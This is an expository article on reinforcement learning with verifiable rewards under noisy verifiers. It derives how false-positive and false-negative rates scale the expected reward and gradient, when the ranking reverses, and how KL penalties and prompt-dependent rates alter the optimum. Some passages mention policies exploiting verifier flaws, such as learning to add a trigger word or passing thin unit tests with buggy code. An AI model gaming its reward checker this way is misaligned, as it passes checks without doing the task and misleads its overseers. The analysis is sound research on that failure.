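# Reward invariance when verifier noise depends only on answer correctness

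## Imperfect verifiers and the noise model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where software can check the answer. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker called the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The verifier can be a script that compares the final number with an answer key, a set of unit tests that run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, or a second language model that judges the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The reward is cheap and needs no human annotators, and researchers widely assumed that it would be hard for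 a model to cheat.

Verifiers can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, or accept wrong ones. A simple model assumes that the probability of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. Under that model, the average reward rises linearly with the probability that the answer is correct, so training on a faulty verifier can still favour the same behaviour as training on a perfect one. How far this holds depends on how often the verifier errs and whether real verifiers' errors fit the model.

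### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to each possible answer y, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into sampling, scoring, normalizing and updating.

Take the prompt "What is 1/6 + 1/6?" The policy samples eight answers, and four of them are right. The verifier returns a verdict r for each answer, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The update then shifts θ a little. Its direction comes from the policy gradient, the slope of the average reward with respect to the parameters:

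∇_θ E[r] = E[ r · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ]

E is the average over the answers the policy would write. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which a change of parameters makes answer y more likely, and the reward sets how hard the update pushes that way. No one can average over all possible answers, so the training program uses the G answers it has sampled, with a learning rate η that fixes the step size:

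Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ rᵢ · ∇_θ log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

With rewards of 0 and 1, this plain version raises the probability of accepted answers and makes no update for rejected ones, which lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

Most RLVR work uses a variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO keeps the same update but replaces each reward rᵢ with an advantage Aᵢ, which measures the answer against the others in its group:

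Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

Here r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. The original formula had no ε. Later versions add this tiny constant because, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, the standard deviation can be zero or close to it. It is zero when all the answers receive the same verdict, in which case every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, while *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a study of noisy rewards in code generation, sampled 16.

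Subtracting the group's mean reward gives accepted answers a positive advantage and rejected answers a negative one, so the update now pushes rejected answers down as well as accepted answers up. The average direction of the update does not change, because the subtracted mean multiplies the terms ∇_θ log π_θ, which average to zero over the policy's own answers. They average to zero because any gain in probability for some answers is a loss for others. (Each answer also counts toward its own group's mean, which shortens the average step by a factor of 1 − 1/G.) The subtraction makes the estimate from a small sample steadier. The older algorithm that *Tulu 3* used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network to predict the reward for this purpose, and GRPO does not.

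Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages separately for each prompt. If the verifier accepts four answers out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. If it accepts only one, that answer receives +2.65 and each of the other seven receives −0.38. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers share the same verdict, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The Dr. GRPO variant drops the division. The textbook notes that this gives less weight to questions the model almost always gets wrong, where a rare success may be a valuable signal.

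In practice, training also restrains the policy with clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). Plesner and colleagues removed the incentive to move a probability outside the range of 0.8 to 1.28 times its old value. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight β. The objective in *Tulu 3* is the verifier's reward minus this penalty, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and Plesner and colleagues set it to zero.

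### Two kinds of error

Let c = 1 if an answer is correct and c = 0 if it is wrong. A perfect verifier would always return r = c. A real one can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects. Someone who adds 1/6 and 1/6 by multiplying the denominators gets 12/36, which equals 1/3. A checker that compares strings returns 0 because "12/36" and "1/3" differ, an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Suppose one of the four right answers in the group above took this form. A perfect verifier would have given it an advantage of +1. The string checker gives it −0.77, the same as each of the four wrong answers, so the update makes a right answer less likely.

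A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. For example, a policy asked for a program that finds the largest number in a list might write one that returns the last number. The program passes if every test uses a list in ascending order. Thin test suites are common. Plesner and colleagues trained their models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and they point out that passing a finite set of tests does not prove a program correct on every input. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment with weak test suites, close to half of the reward leaked during training went to programs with real bugs.

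c has to mean actual correctness, not the verdict of a better verifier. The experiment counted a reward as leaked when a program passed the weak tests but failed stricter ones, and the stricter tests evidently failed some sound programs too. The definition of c also depends on the designer's goal. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive. In RLVR, c usually depends only on the final answer.

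Two probabilities describe the errors:

- the false-positive rate, e₀ = Pr(r = 1 | c = 0), the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer;
- the false-negative rate, e₁ = Pr(r = 0 | c = 1), the chance that it rejects a right one.

For a verifier with e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, the chance of each verdict is as follows.

| | Right answer (c = 1) | Wrong answer (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (r = 1) | 1 − e₁ = 0.7 | e₀ = 0.1 |
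| Rejected (r = 0) | e₁ = 0.3 | 1 − e₀ = 0.9 |

Each column adds up to one. The gap between the two numbers in the top row is Youden's index:

J = 1 − e₀ − e₁ = (1 − e₁) − e₀

Here J is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The index ranges from −1 for a verifier that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect one. It is 0 for a verifier that decides by coin toss or accepts everything, because its verdicts carry no information about correctness.

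J depends only on the verifier, which makes it more useful than the share of verdicts that are correct. Let p be the policy's accuracy, the chance that its answer is right, and q the acceptance rate, the chance that the verifier accepts the answer. If p = 0.5, the verifier in the table accepts 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40% of answers, and seven in eight of those are right. If p = 0.05, the same verifier accepts 13% of answers, and nearly three quarters of those are wrong, but J is still 0.6. Its verdicts on this weaker policy are correct 89% of the time, whereas a useless verifier that rejected everything would be correct 95% of the time with a J of 0.

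### The independence assumption

Two error rates are enough to describe a verifier only if the errors have no other pattern. The assumption is:

Pr(r = 1 | x, y, c) = Pr(r = 1 | c)

Given the answer's correctness c, the verdict is independent of the prompt and of everything else about the answer, including its length, format, language and method. Such a verifier is equivalent to a perfect one whose verdicts are then flipped at random, with 10% of rejections becoming acceptances and 30% of acceptances becoming rejections, regardless of the text. Cai and colleagues call this flipping process a reward channel and split the assumption into two conditions. The flip rates must not vary with x or y, and, given c, the flips must be independent of the randomness by which the policy samples its answers. The second condition matters because the policy gradient multiplies each verdict by ∇_θ log π_θ(y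 | x), so errors that cluster on certain answers push the policy toward or away from those answers.

The condition applies to each answer individually, so mistakes on different answers to the same prompt may occur independently or all together.

Read strictly, the assumption excludes most verifiers that are ordinary programs. A string checker that always accepts 1/3 and rejects 12/36 has an error probability of either 0 or 1 on a right answer, depending on how the policy wrote the fraction. The model is exact when an experimenter flips verdicts with a random number generator. For an ordinary verifier, the two rates are averages over the answers the policy produces, so Cai and colleagues treat them as "effective noise rates".

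The same question arises for faulty labels in training data, where *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) distinguishes symmetric, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise. Noise is symmetric when e₀ = e₁, as with a verifier that flips 20% of all verdicts, which has J = 0.6. Class-conditional noise allows e₀ and e₁ to differ, as in the table, where J is also 0.6. Symmetric noise is a special case of class-conditional noise, and both satisfy the independence assumption.

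Instance-dependent noise violates the assumption that errors depend only on correctness, because the chance of an error varies with the content of the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic, and reserve "random" for errors that are independent of prompt and answer once correctness is given. They tested verifiers that accepted any output containing a chosen word, such as "Certainly", and verifiers that rejected right answers written in English. The two error rates stay constant during training under random noise, but they can change under systematic errors because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them. For example, if a verifier accepts every answer containing "Certainly" and otherwise judges correctly, its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that contain the word. That share grows as the policy learns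 to use the word, so no fixed e₀ describes the verifier.

### Where the model comes from

Angluin and Laird introduced random classification noise in 1988, in a theory of learning from examples where chance flips each label at a single rate below one half. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) lets the rate differ between the two classes. Natarajan and colleagues had shown in 2013 how to learn from such class-conditional noise when the error rates are known. They altered the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, so that its average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true ones. Their formula, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates, divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates. This quantity is J, the index that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, where sick and healthy patients take the place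 of right and wrong answers. In 2020, Wang, Liu and Li carried the approach into reinforcement learning, with a matrix of error rates for the reward. An important difference between RLVR and ordinary learning with noisy labels is that the policy writes the answers that the verifier judges, so the labeled examples change during training.

### Clashing symbols

Papers on verifier noise share the model but not the notation.

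| Quantity | Symbol here | Cai and colleagues | Rad and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | e₀ | ρ₀ | δ_FP | b | ρ⁺ |
| False-negative rate | e₁ | ρ₁ | δ_FN | a | ρ⁻ |
| Youden's index | J | 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ | J | 1 − a − b | J |

The most confusing difference in notation is the letter p. Rad and colleagues use it for the share of wrong answers, so their p falls toward zero when training succeeds, while Plesner and colleagues use it for the probability of a flip. Cai and colleagues use J for the training objective, which is unrelated to Youden's index. From here on, p is the share of right answers and J is Youden's index, 1 − e₀ − e₁.

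## Why the best policy stays the same, and when it reverses

A wrong answer earns reward 1 with probability e₀ and reward 0 otherwise, so its average reward is e₀. A right answer earns reward 1 with probability 1 − e₁, and that is its average reward. Because c is either 0 or 1, one formula covers both cases:

E[r | c] = (1 − c) · e₀ + c · (1 − e₁)

Collecting the terms that contain c gives

E[r | c] = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) · c = e₀ + J · c

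This is Proposition 3.2 of Cai and colleagues and equation 2 in the survey by Gupta and Joshi. Such a function is called affine, meaning that it is a constant plus a multiple of the variable. For the verifier with e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.6c, which is 0.1 for a wrong answer and 0.7 for a right one.

Whole policies fall on the same line. A policy with accuracy p writes a right answer with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is

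E[r] = p · (1 − e₁) + (1 − p) · e₀ = e₀ + J · p

The reward is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so the average reward is the acceptance rate, q = e₀ + J·p. This formula relies on the independence assumption, under which every right answer has the same chance of acceptance, 1 − e₁, and every wrong answer has the same chance, e₀.

During training, engineers see the acceptance rate q but usually not the accuracy p. The acceptance rate can only range from e₀, when every answer is wrong, to 1 − e₁, when every answer is right. With the verifier above, a policy whose reward curve levels off at 0.7 may therefore be making no mistakes. If both error rates are known, the accuracy is p = (q − e₀)/J. For example, an acceptance rate of 46% means an accuracy of (0.46 − 0.1)/0.6 = 60%.

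### The ranking of policies

Suppose that policies A and B face the same verifier. Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other removes e₀:

q_A − q_B = J · (p_A − p_B)

If J is positive, the two differences have the same sign, which means the verifier accepts the more accurate policy's answers more often. This holds for any pair of policies, so the noise doesn't change how policies rank. The table below compares a policy that is right 40% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time.

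| e₀ | e₁ | J | Acceptance rate at 40% accuracy | Acceptance rate at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 34% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 64% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 48% | 42% |

Because the noise preserves every comparison between policies, the best policy in any set stays the best in that set. This matters because a model of a given size, trained for a given time, can reach only some policies, and a perfect policy may not be among them. If the noise preserved only the top of the ranking, the best reachable policy could change.

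Differences in acceptance rate are also proportional to differences in accuracy. As long as J is not zero, an improvement from 40% to 60% accuracy changes the acceptance rate twice as much as an improvement from 40% to 50%, whatever the error rates. This makes it safe to average over prompts when the same e₀ and J apply to all of them. Suppose policy A does better on algebra and policy B on geometry. If J is positive, A's gain in acceptance on algebra outweighs its loss on geometry exactly when its gain in accuracy does.

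Acceptance rates from different verifiers can't be compared in this way. The verifier in the last row of the table accepts 48% of the weaker policy's answers, while the verifier in the second row accepts only 46% of the stronger policy's. A higher training reward after a change of verifier therefore does not by itself show that accuracy has improved.

The best policy need not be unique. All policies that always answer correctly tie at q = 1 − e₁, however they word their answers. Rad and colleagues treat each distinct way of answering as a separate option, and in their analysis GRPO settles on the correct option that had the highest probability at the start.

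### The expected gradient

Training moves the policy by small steps, so the direction of each step has to survive the noise as well. The average update with a perfect verifier is the gradient of accuracy, ∇_θ p = E[c · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)]. With a noisy verifier, c gives way to the verdict r. Under the independence assumption, averaging over the verifier's errors turns r into e₀ + J·c:

E[r · ∇_θ log π_θ] = E[(e₀ + J · c) · ∇_θ log π_θ]

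= e₀ · E[∇_θ log π_θ] + J · E[c · ∇_θ log π_θ]

The average of ∇_θ log π_θ over the policy's own answers is zero, so the term with e₀ drops out and leaves

∇_θ q = J · ∇_θ p

We can see how the constant disappears in a policy with a single parameter z, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right answer. The derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. At p = 0.4, a perfect verifier gives a reward of 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, so the average gradient with respect to z is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

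The verifier with e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3 accepts 70% of the right answers, which contribute 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168. It also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, which contribute 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.024. The total is 0.144, or 0.6 times the clean value. A 10% chance of reward shared by right and wrong answers would, on its own, have no net effect on z, because the right answers would raise it by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024 and the wrong answers would lower it by the same amount. The false positives therefore only cancel part of the reward for right answers.

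Since the gradients are proportional at every setting of the parameters, the two objectives have the same local optima, flat regions and uphill directions. Training with the noisy verifier can therefore get stuck at the same local optima as training with a perfect one. The noise still slows learning, because it makes the slopes shallower and each step more erratic.

Under the assumptions of Cai and colleagues, the average uncorrected gradient is the clean gradient multiplied by a positive factor J, so the two point in the same direction. They note in an appendix that such a factor can be absorbed into the learning rate, and that adding a constant to the reward does not change the expected gradient. They still describe the uncorrected gradient as biased and warn that the policy will learn from the verifier's mistakes. It is biased in the statistical sense, because its average differs from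 the clean gradient, though only in size.

Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting the group's mean in GRPO removes e₀ directly, and the factor J is exact for the mean-subtracted rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor that depends on the policy's accuracy. Rad and colleagues calculate that the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong answer by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Since σ is positive, the sign of J still determines which kind of answer gains probability.

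### When the error rates sum to more than one

J is negative when e₀ is larger than 1 − e₁, meaning that the verifier accepts a wrong answer more often than a right one. The verifier in the last row of the table accepts 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Its acceptance rate, q = 0.6 − 0.3p, falls as p rises, so the ranking of policies reverses and the best policy under this verifier always answers wrongly. In the example with one parameter, the average push on z becomes 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.072, which is −0.3 times the clean value, so each step lowers accuracy on average.

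The condition concerns the sum of the two rates, so J cannot be negative if neither exceeds one half. One rate can be well above one half without causing a reversal. In the third row of the table, for example, the verifier accepts 60% of wrong answers but 70% of right ones. For a policy that is right 10% of the time, 57% of this verifier's verdicts are mistakes, yet the expected update still favours right answers.

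The opposite case is more dangerous because the verifier looks reliable. Suppose a very strict verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, perhaps because right answers to hard problems tend to come in forms it cannot parse. On a policy with 5% accuracy, 90% of its verdicts are correct. But the verifier's J is −0.03, so training on it slowly makes the policy worse.

Rad and colleagues modelled GRPO as a continuous flow of probability between right and wrong answers, averaging out the randomness of sampling. In this model, accuracy that starts strictly between 0 and 1 climbs toward 1 if J is positive and falls toward 0 if J is negative. If J = 0, accuracy doesn't change on average, whatever its current value, so a real policy trained on finite samples drifts at random.

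Cai and colleagues assume from the start that e₀ + e₁ is below one, which excludes the reversal from their analysis. The identity holds without this assumption, because the algebra is the same for any pair of rates.

A strongly negative J usually means there is a mistake in the setup. For example, test runners commonly return exit code 0 when every test passes and 1 when a test fails, so a script that used the exit code as the reward would have a J of −1. Gupta and Joshi suggest that a similar reversal occurred in an experiment with rubrics, the lists of criteria by which a judge scores an answer. Negating the criteria cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving some criteria out caused a much gentler decline. They liken the negated rubrics to a negative J and the incomplete ones to a small positive J, but they did not calculate J for either.

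### Repairing a reversed verifier

A verifier that is wrong in a consistent direction still carries information about correctness. Replace each verdict r by its opposite, r′ = 1 − r. The new verifier accepts a wrong answer when the old one rejected it, so its false-positive rate is 1 − e₀. It rejects a right answer when the old one accepted it, so its false-negative rate is 1 − e₁. Its Youden's index is

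J′ = 1 − (1 − e₀) − (1 − e₁) = e₀ + e₁ − 1 = −J

Reversing the verdicts of the verifier with rates of 0.6 and 0.7 gives rates of 0.4 and 0.3, so J′ is 0.3. The verifier then accepts 52% of answers from the policy with 40% accuracy and 58% from the policy with 60% accuracy, so the ranking is correct again. Deciding whether to reverse the verdicts requires only the sign of J, not an estimate of either rate.

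No such repair exists when J = 0. If the designer assigns reward a to each acceptance and b to each rejection, a right answer receives (a − b)·J more than a wrong one on average, which is zero for every a and b. Collecting more verdicts does not help either, because the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) use linear algebra to reach the same boundary. Whenever their matrix of error rates is invertible, they can construct a substitute reward whose average equals the true reward. For a reward with two values, the determinant of the matrix is J, so the construction works for any nonzero J, including negative values. For the verifier with J = −0.3, their formula assigns −1.33 to an acceptance and +2 to a rejection. A right answer then averages 0.3 × (−1.33) + 0.7 × 2 = 1, and a wrong one averages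 0.6 × (−1.33) + 0.4 × 2 = 0. Because the formula divides by J, it reverses the verdicts when J is negative.

A designer has to know that the verifier is reversed, but cannot tell this from the acceptance rate. A verifier with a false positive rate of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.7 accepts 48% of answers from a policy with 40% accuracy. A verifier with rates of 0.3 and 0.4 also accepts 48% of answers from a policy with 60% accuracy. The verdicts have the same distribution, but the best policy for one verifier is the worst for the other. Exchanging "right" and "wrong" throughout always produces such a matching case. To tell the two apart, the designer needs some answers whose correctness is known independently, so that they can compare how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers.

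Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, describe the same three cases for faulty labels. They measure the noise by the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative and the share labelled negative that are really positive. When these two contamination rates sum to one, learning is impossible, and when they sum to more, swapping the two groups of examples solves the problem. The contamination rates differ from e₀ and e₁ because they also depend on how common each class is, but they sum to more than one exactly when e₀ and e₁ do. They add that, in general, one cannot identify the noise parameters from the corrupted data without further assumptions.

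### Why classification is different

In classification, the same noise can change the best decision. Suppose a spam filter receives an email x that has probability η(x) of being spam. The filter makes the fewest mistakes if it predicts "spam" when η(x) is above 1/2.

Now suppose that the training labels are noisy, with ordinary emails marked as spam at rate e₀ and spam marked as ordinary at rate e₁. The probability that email x carries the label "spam" is η̃(x) = e₀ + J·η(x), the same straight line as before. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, used this relation to find the filter that agrees most often with the noisy labels. That filter predicts "spam" when η̃(x) is above 1/2, which means when

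η(x) > (1/2 − e₀)/J

With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, the threshold moves from 1/2 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. An email with a 60% chance of being spam has a 46% chance of being labeled "spam". Because 46% is below 50%, the filter wrongly predicts "not spam". The same numbers appear in the second row of the table above, but the 46% acceptance rate caused no problem there because it was compared only with another policy's 34%.

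In RLVR, e₀ is part of the average reward of every answer and cancels when two answers or two policies are compared. A filter chooses between two predictions that the noise affects differently. For an email x, the prediction "spam" agrees with the noisy label with probability η̃, and "not spam" agrees with probability 1 − η̃. The advantage of predicting "spam" is therefore

2η̃ − 1 = J · (2η − 1) + (e₀ − e₁)

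The first term is J times the advantage on clean labels, as in RLVR. The second is an additional term that favours whichever label the noise makes more common. At η = 0.6, the clean advantage is 0.2. Multiplying it by J = 0.6 gives 0.12, and adding e₀ − e₁ = −0.2 gives −0.08, so the preferred prediction changes.

The leftover term vanishes when e₀ = e₁. With symmetric noise below one half, the threshold (1/2 − e)/(1 − 2e) is 1/2 for any e, so the best filter for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. Unequal rates can do much more damage than in the example. With e₀ = 0.6 and e₁ = 0.3, J is still positive, but every email is more likely than not to be labeled "spam", so the filter that agrees best with the labels always predicts "spam". A policy trained on a verifier with the same error rates would still improve on average.

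In the spam example, the noise acts on the email's label, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. The noise model for RLVR instead assumes that the noise depends only on whether the policy's answer is correct. Yes-or-no questions with a faulty answer key therefore belong with classification. If the key wrongly marks some "yes" questions as "no", the chance that the verifier misjudges an answer depends on the question, which breaks the independence assumption.

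Natarajan and colleagues restored the clean optimum by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently. A filter that thresholds the noisy probability η̃ at (1 − e₁ + e₀)/2 instead of 1/2 makes the same decisions as the best clean filter. For e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, this threshold is 0.4, so the email with a 46% chance of carrying the label "spam" is now classified correctly. Weighting a missed email labelled "spam" by 0.6 and a false alarm by 0.4 during training has the same effect. The weighted error on noisy labels is then an affine function of the ordinary error on clean labels, with slope J/2, so the same filter minimizes both. Unlike the policy gradient, this method requires an estimate of the noise, or at least a search over weights.

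Some measures of a classifier's performance share the invariance of RLVR. Menon and colleagues studied the balanced error, which is the average of a classifier's own false-positive and false-negative rates, with both classes counted equally however common they are. With contamination rates α and β, they proved that

noisy balanced error = (1 − α − β) · clean balanced error + (α + β)/2

As long as the two contamination rates sum to less than one, the classifier with the lowest balanced error on corrupted data also has the lowest on clean data, even if the rates are unequal. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, follows the same formula. Suppose half of all emails are spam and the label errors are again 0.1 and 0.3. Then one eighth of the emails labelled "spam" are ordinary, and one quarter of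 those labelled "not spam" are spam. A filter with an AUC of 0.9 on clean labels scores 0.75 on the noisy ones, and one with 0.8 scores about 0.69, so their order is unchanged.

Like a policy's acceptance rate, the AUC depends only on comparisons between examples, with no fixed cut-off. The balanced error is robust to noise because a filter that always predicts the more common label scores exactly 1/2 on both clean and noisy data, so it gains nothing by doing so. Ordinary accuracy does reward always predicting the more common label. In the same example, only 40% of the emails are labelled "spam", so a filter that never predicts "spam" agrees with 60% of the labels but classifies only half of the emails correctly. Menon and colleagues also showed that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only the balanced error and its multiples keep an affine relation to the clean value under every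 such corruption.

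## What the result requires

The proof of invariance assumes that training maximizes only the average verdict. It also assumes that the same two error rates apply to every prompt, that rewards have only two levels, and that each answer receives a single verdict whose errors depend only on correctness. Real training setups break these assumptions, and the consequences range from somewhat lower accuracy to an optimal policy that always answers incorrectly.

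### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. For a single prompt, this problem has an exact solution. Take the reference model's probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(average reward/β), and rescale the results so that they sum to one. Under the independence assumption the average reward is e₀ + J·c. The factor exp(e₀/β) is the same for every answer and disappears in the rescaling, which leaves

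π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(J · c/β)

Every correct answer gains the same factor, so the odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(J/β). For example, if the reference model is right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and β = 0.2, the odds become 0.25 × exp(5J).

| J | Factor on the odds | Optimal accuracy | Penalty with the same effect under a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
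| 1 | 148 | 97% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 89% | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 7.4 | 65% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | none |
| −0.2 | 0.37 | 8% | none |

The last column follows from factoring J out of the objective, which gives e₀ + J · [p − (β/J) · KL]. For positive J, training with a noisy verifier and penalty coefficient β has the same optimum as training with a perfect verifier and coefficient β/J. This is because the noise shrinks the reward gain from a right answer but leaves the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model unchanged. If J is known, lowering the coefficient to J·β, here 0.08, undoes the effect and brings the optimal accuracy back to 97%.

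The penalty can also change the ranking of policies. Moving from 20% to 60% accuracy requires a KL divergence of at least 0.38, and moving to 95% requires at least 1.34. At these minimum divergences, with a perfect verifier and β = 0.2, the 95% policy scores 0.68 and the 60% policy scores 0.52. At J = 0.4, leaving out the constant e₀, the 95% policy scores 0.11 and the 60% policy scores 0.16, so the less accurate policy ranks higher.

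The size of the effect depends on β. With the value of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula puts the optimum above 99.9% for J = 0.4 and at 75% for J = 0.1. Cai and colleagues trained with β = 0.001, at which even J = 0.01 would make almost no difference. They note in an appendix that the factor J can be read as a change in the trade-off between reward and KL. Gupta and Joshi also list KL regularization among the conditions under which random errors lower final accuracy instead of only delaying it.

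Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for GRPO. Without the penalty, their model drives accuracy to 0 or 1. With it, the reward and the penalty balance at a single accuracy in between, which lies above the reference accuracy if J is positive, equals it if J = 0, and lies below it if J is negative. Written in terms of accuracy, their balance condition is

log-odds(p*) − log-odds(p_ref) = (η · κ/β) · (J/σ) · p*(1 − p*)

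where κ is a number of at most 2 that is larger when the policy concentrates on fewer distinct answers. In the exact solution above, the right-hand side is simply J/β. The factor 1/σ comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and it makes the balance depend on the type of error as well as on J. With η·κ/β = 5 and a reference accuracy of 20%, a perfect verifier gives 71%. At J = 0.4, the balance is at 47% if all the errors are false negatives and at 45% if all of them are false positives.

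The factor p*(1 − p*) is harder to justify. Rad and colleagues multiply the reward term by the square of p(1 − p) but the penalty term by only p(1 − p). Ordinary gradient ascent on a penalized objective, with the log-odds as the parameter, would multiply both terms by the same factor, which would cancel at equilibrium. Their equation is therefore reliable about which side of the reference the equilibrium lies on, but less reliable about its exact position.

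Clipping does not move the optimum in this way, because it limits the size of a step without changing the objective. Rad and colleagues calculate that, for small steps, clipping changes the average training path only at second order in the learning rate.

### Rates that differ between prompts

Let e₀(x), e₁(x) and J(x) be the rates on prompt x. The gap in acceptance rate between two policies is then the average over prompts of

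J(x) · (p_A(x) − p_B(x))

The false-positive rates still cancel because both policies get the same prompts, but J(x) now stays inside the average over prompts. If the model can choose its answer to each prompt separately, the policy with the highest expected reward answers correctly wherever J(x) is positive and incorrectly wherever it is negative.

Even when the average J is high, the policy with the highest reward can get some prompts wrong every time. Suppose J is 0.9 on nine prompts out of ten and −0.2 on the tenth. The average is 0.79, but the policy with the highest reward always gets the tenth prompt wrong. A mistake in the answer key can make J negative like this. The verifier rejects every right answer to the prompt and accepts the wrong answer in the key, so e₁ = 1 and J = −e₀.

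Even when J is positive on every prompt, the noise changes how much each prompt counts. This matters because a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps with one kind can hurt another. Suppose half the prompts are algebra with J = 0.9 and half are geometry with J = 0.3. Policy A is right on 70% of the algebra and 40% of the geometry, and policy B is right on 60% of each. B is more accurate overall, at 60% against 55%. But the part of the reward that depends on accuracy is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.375 for A and 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 for B, so A receives the higher reward. A policy that answered every prompt correctly would still receive a higher reward than either. The distortion arises only when the model has to give up accuracy on some prompts to gain it on others.

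GRPO reduces the distortion by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy is right half the time on both kinds of prompt and all verifier errors are false negatives. The average advantage of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, which is 1.81 for algebra and 0.84 for geometry. Geometry therefore has 46% of algebra's weight, compared with 33% without the division.

Error rates that change over time are less of a problem, as long as J stays positive and the errors still depend only on correctness. The same verifier scores all the answers in a group at the same moment, so each step still favours right answers. Rad and colleagues note that their equation describes the direction of learning at each instant, even if the rates drift.

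### More than two reward levels

The result holds for two reward levels because a straight line passes through any two points, here the average rewards of right and wrong answers. Some training setups instead give partial credit, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. With three levels, the averages need not lie on a line or even keep their order.

Suppose an answer deserves 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier reports scores with the following probabilities.

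| True score | Reports 0 | Reports 0.5 | Reports 1 | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The verifier's errors depend only on the true score, and for each true score the verifier is most likely to report the correct one. Yet half-right answers earn more on average than fully right ones, so the best policy under this verifier gives half-right answers. This could happen if the verifier often rounds partial solutions up and sometimes cannot parse long complete ones.

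If the average reported scores for wrong, half-right and fully right answers stay in that order, fully right answers stay at the top, but the ranking of all policies can still change. Suppose the averages were 0, 0.8 and 1. A policy that always gives half-right answers would average 0.8, while one that is fully right 60% of the time and wrong otherwise would average 0.6. Yet the second policy has the higher true average, 0.6 against 0.5. The noise preserves the ranking of all policies only if the average reported score is a constant plus a positive multiple of the true score. One kind of noise that meets this condition replaces a fixed share of scores with a level drawn uniformly at random.

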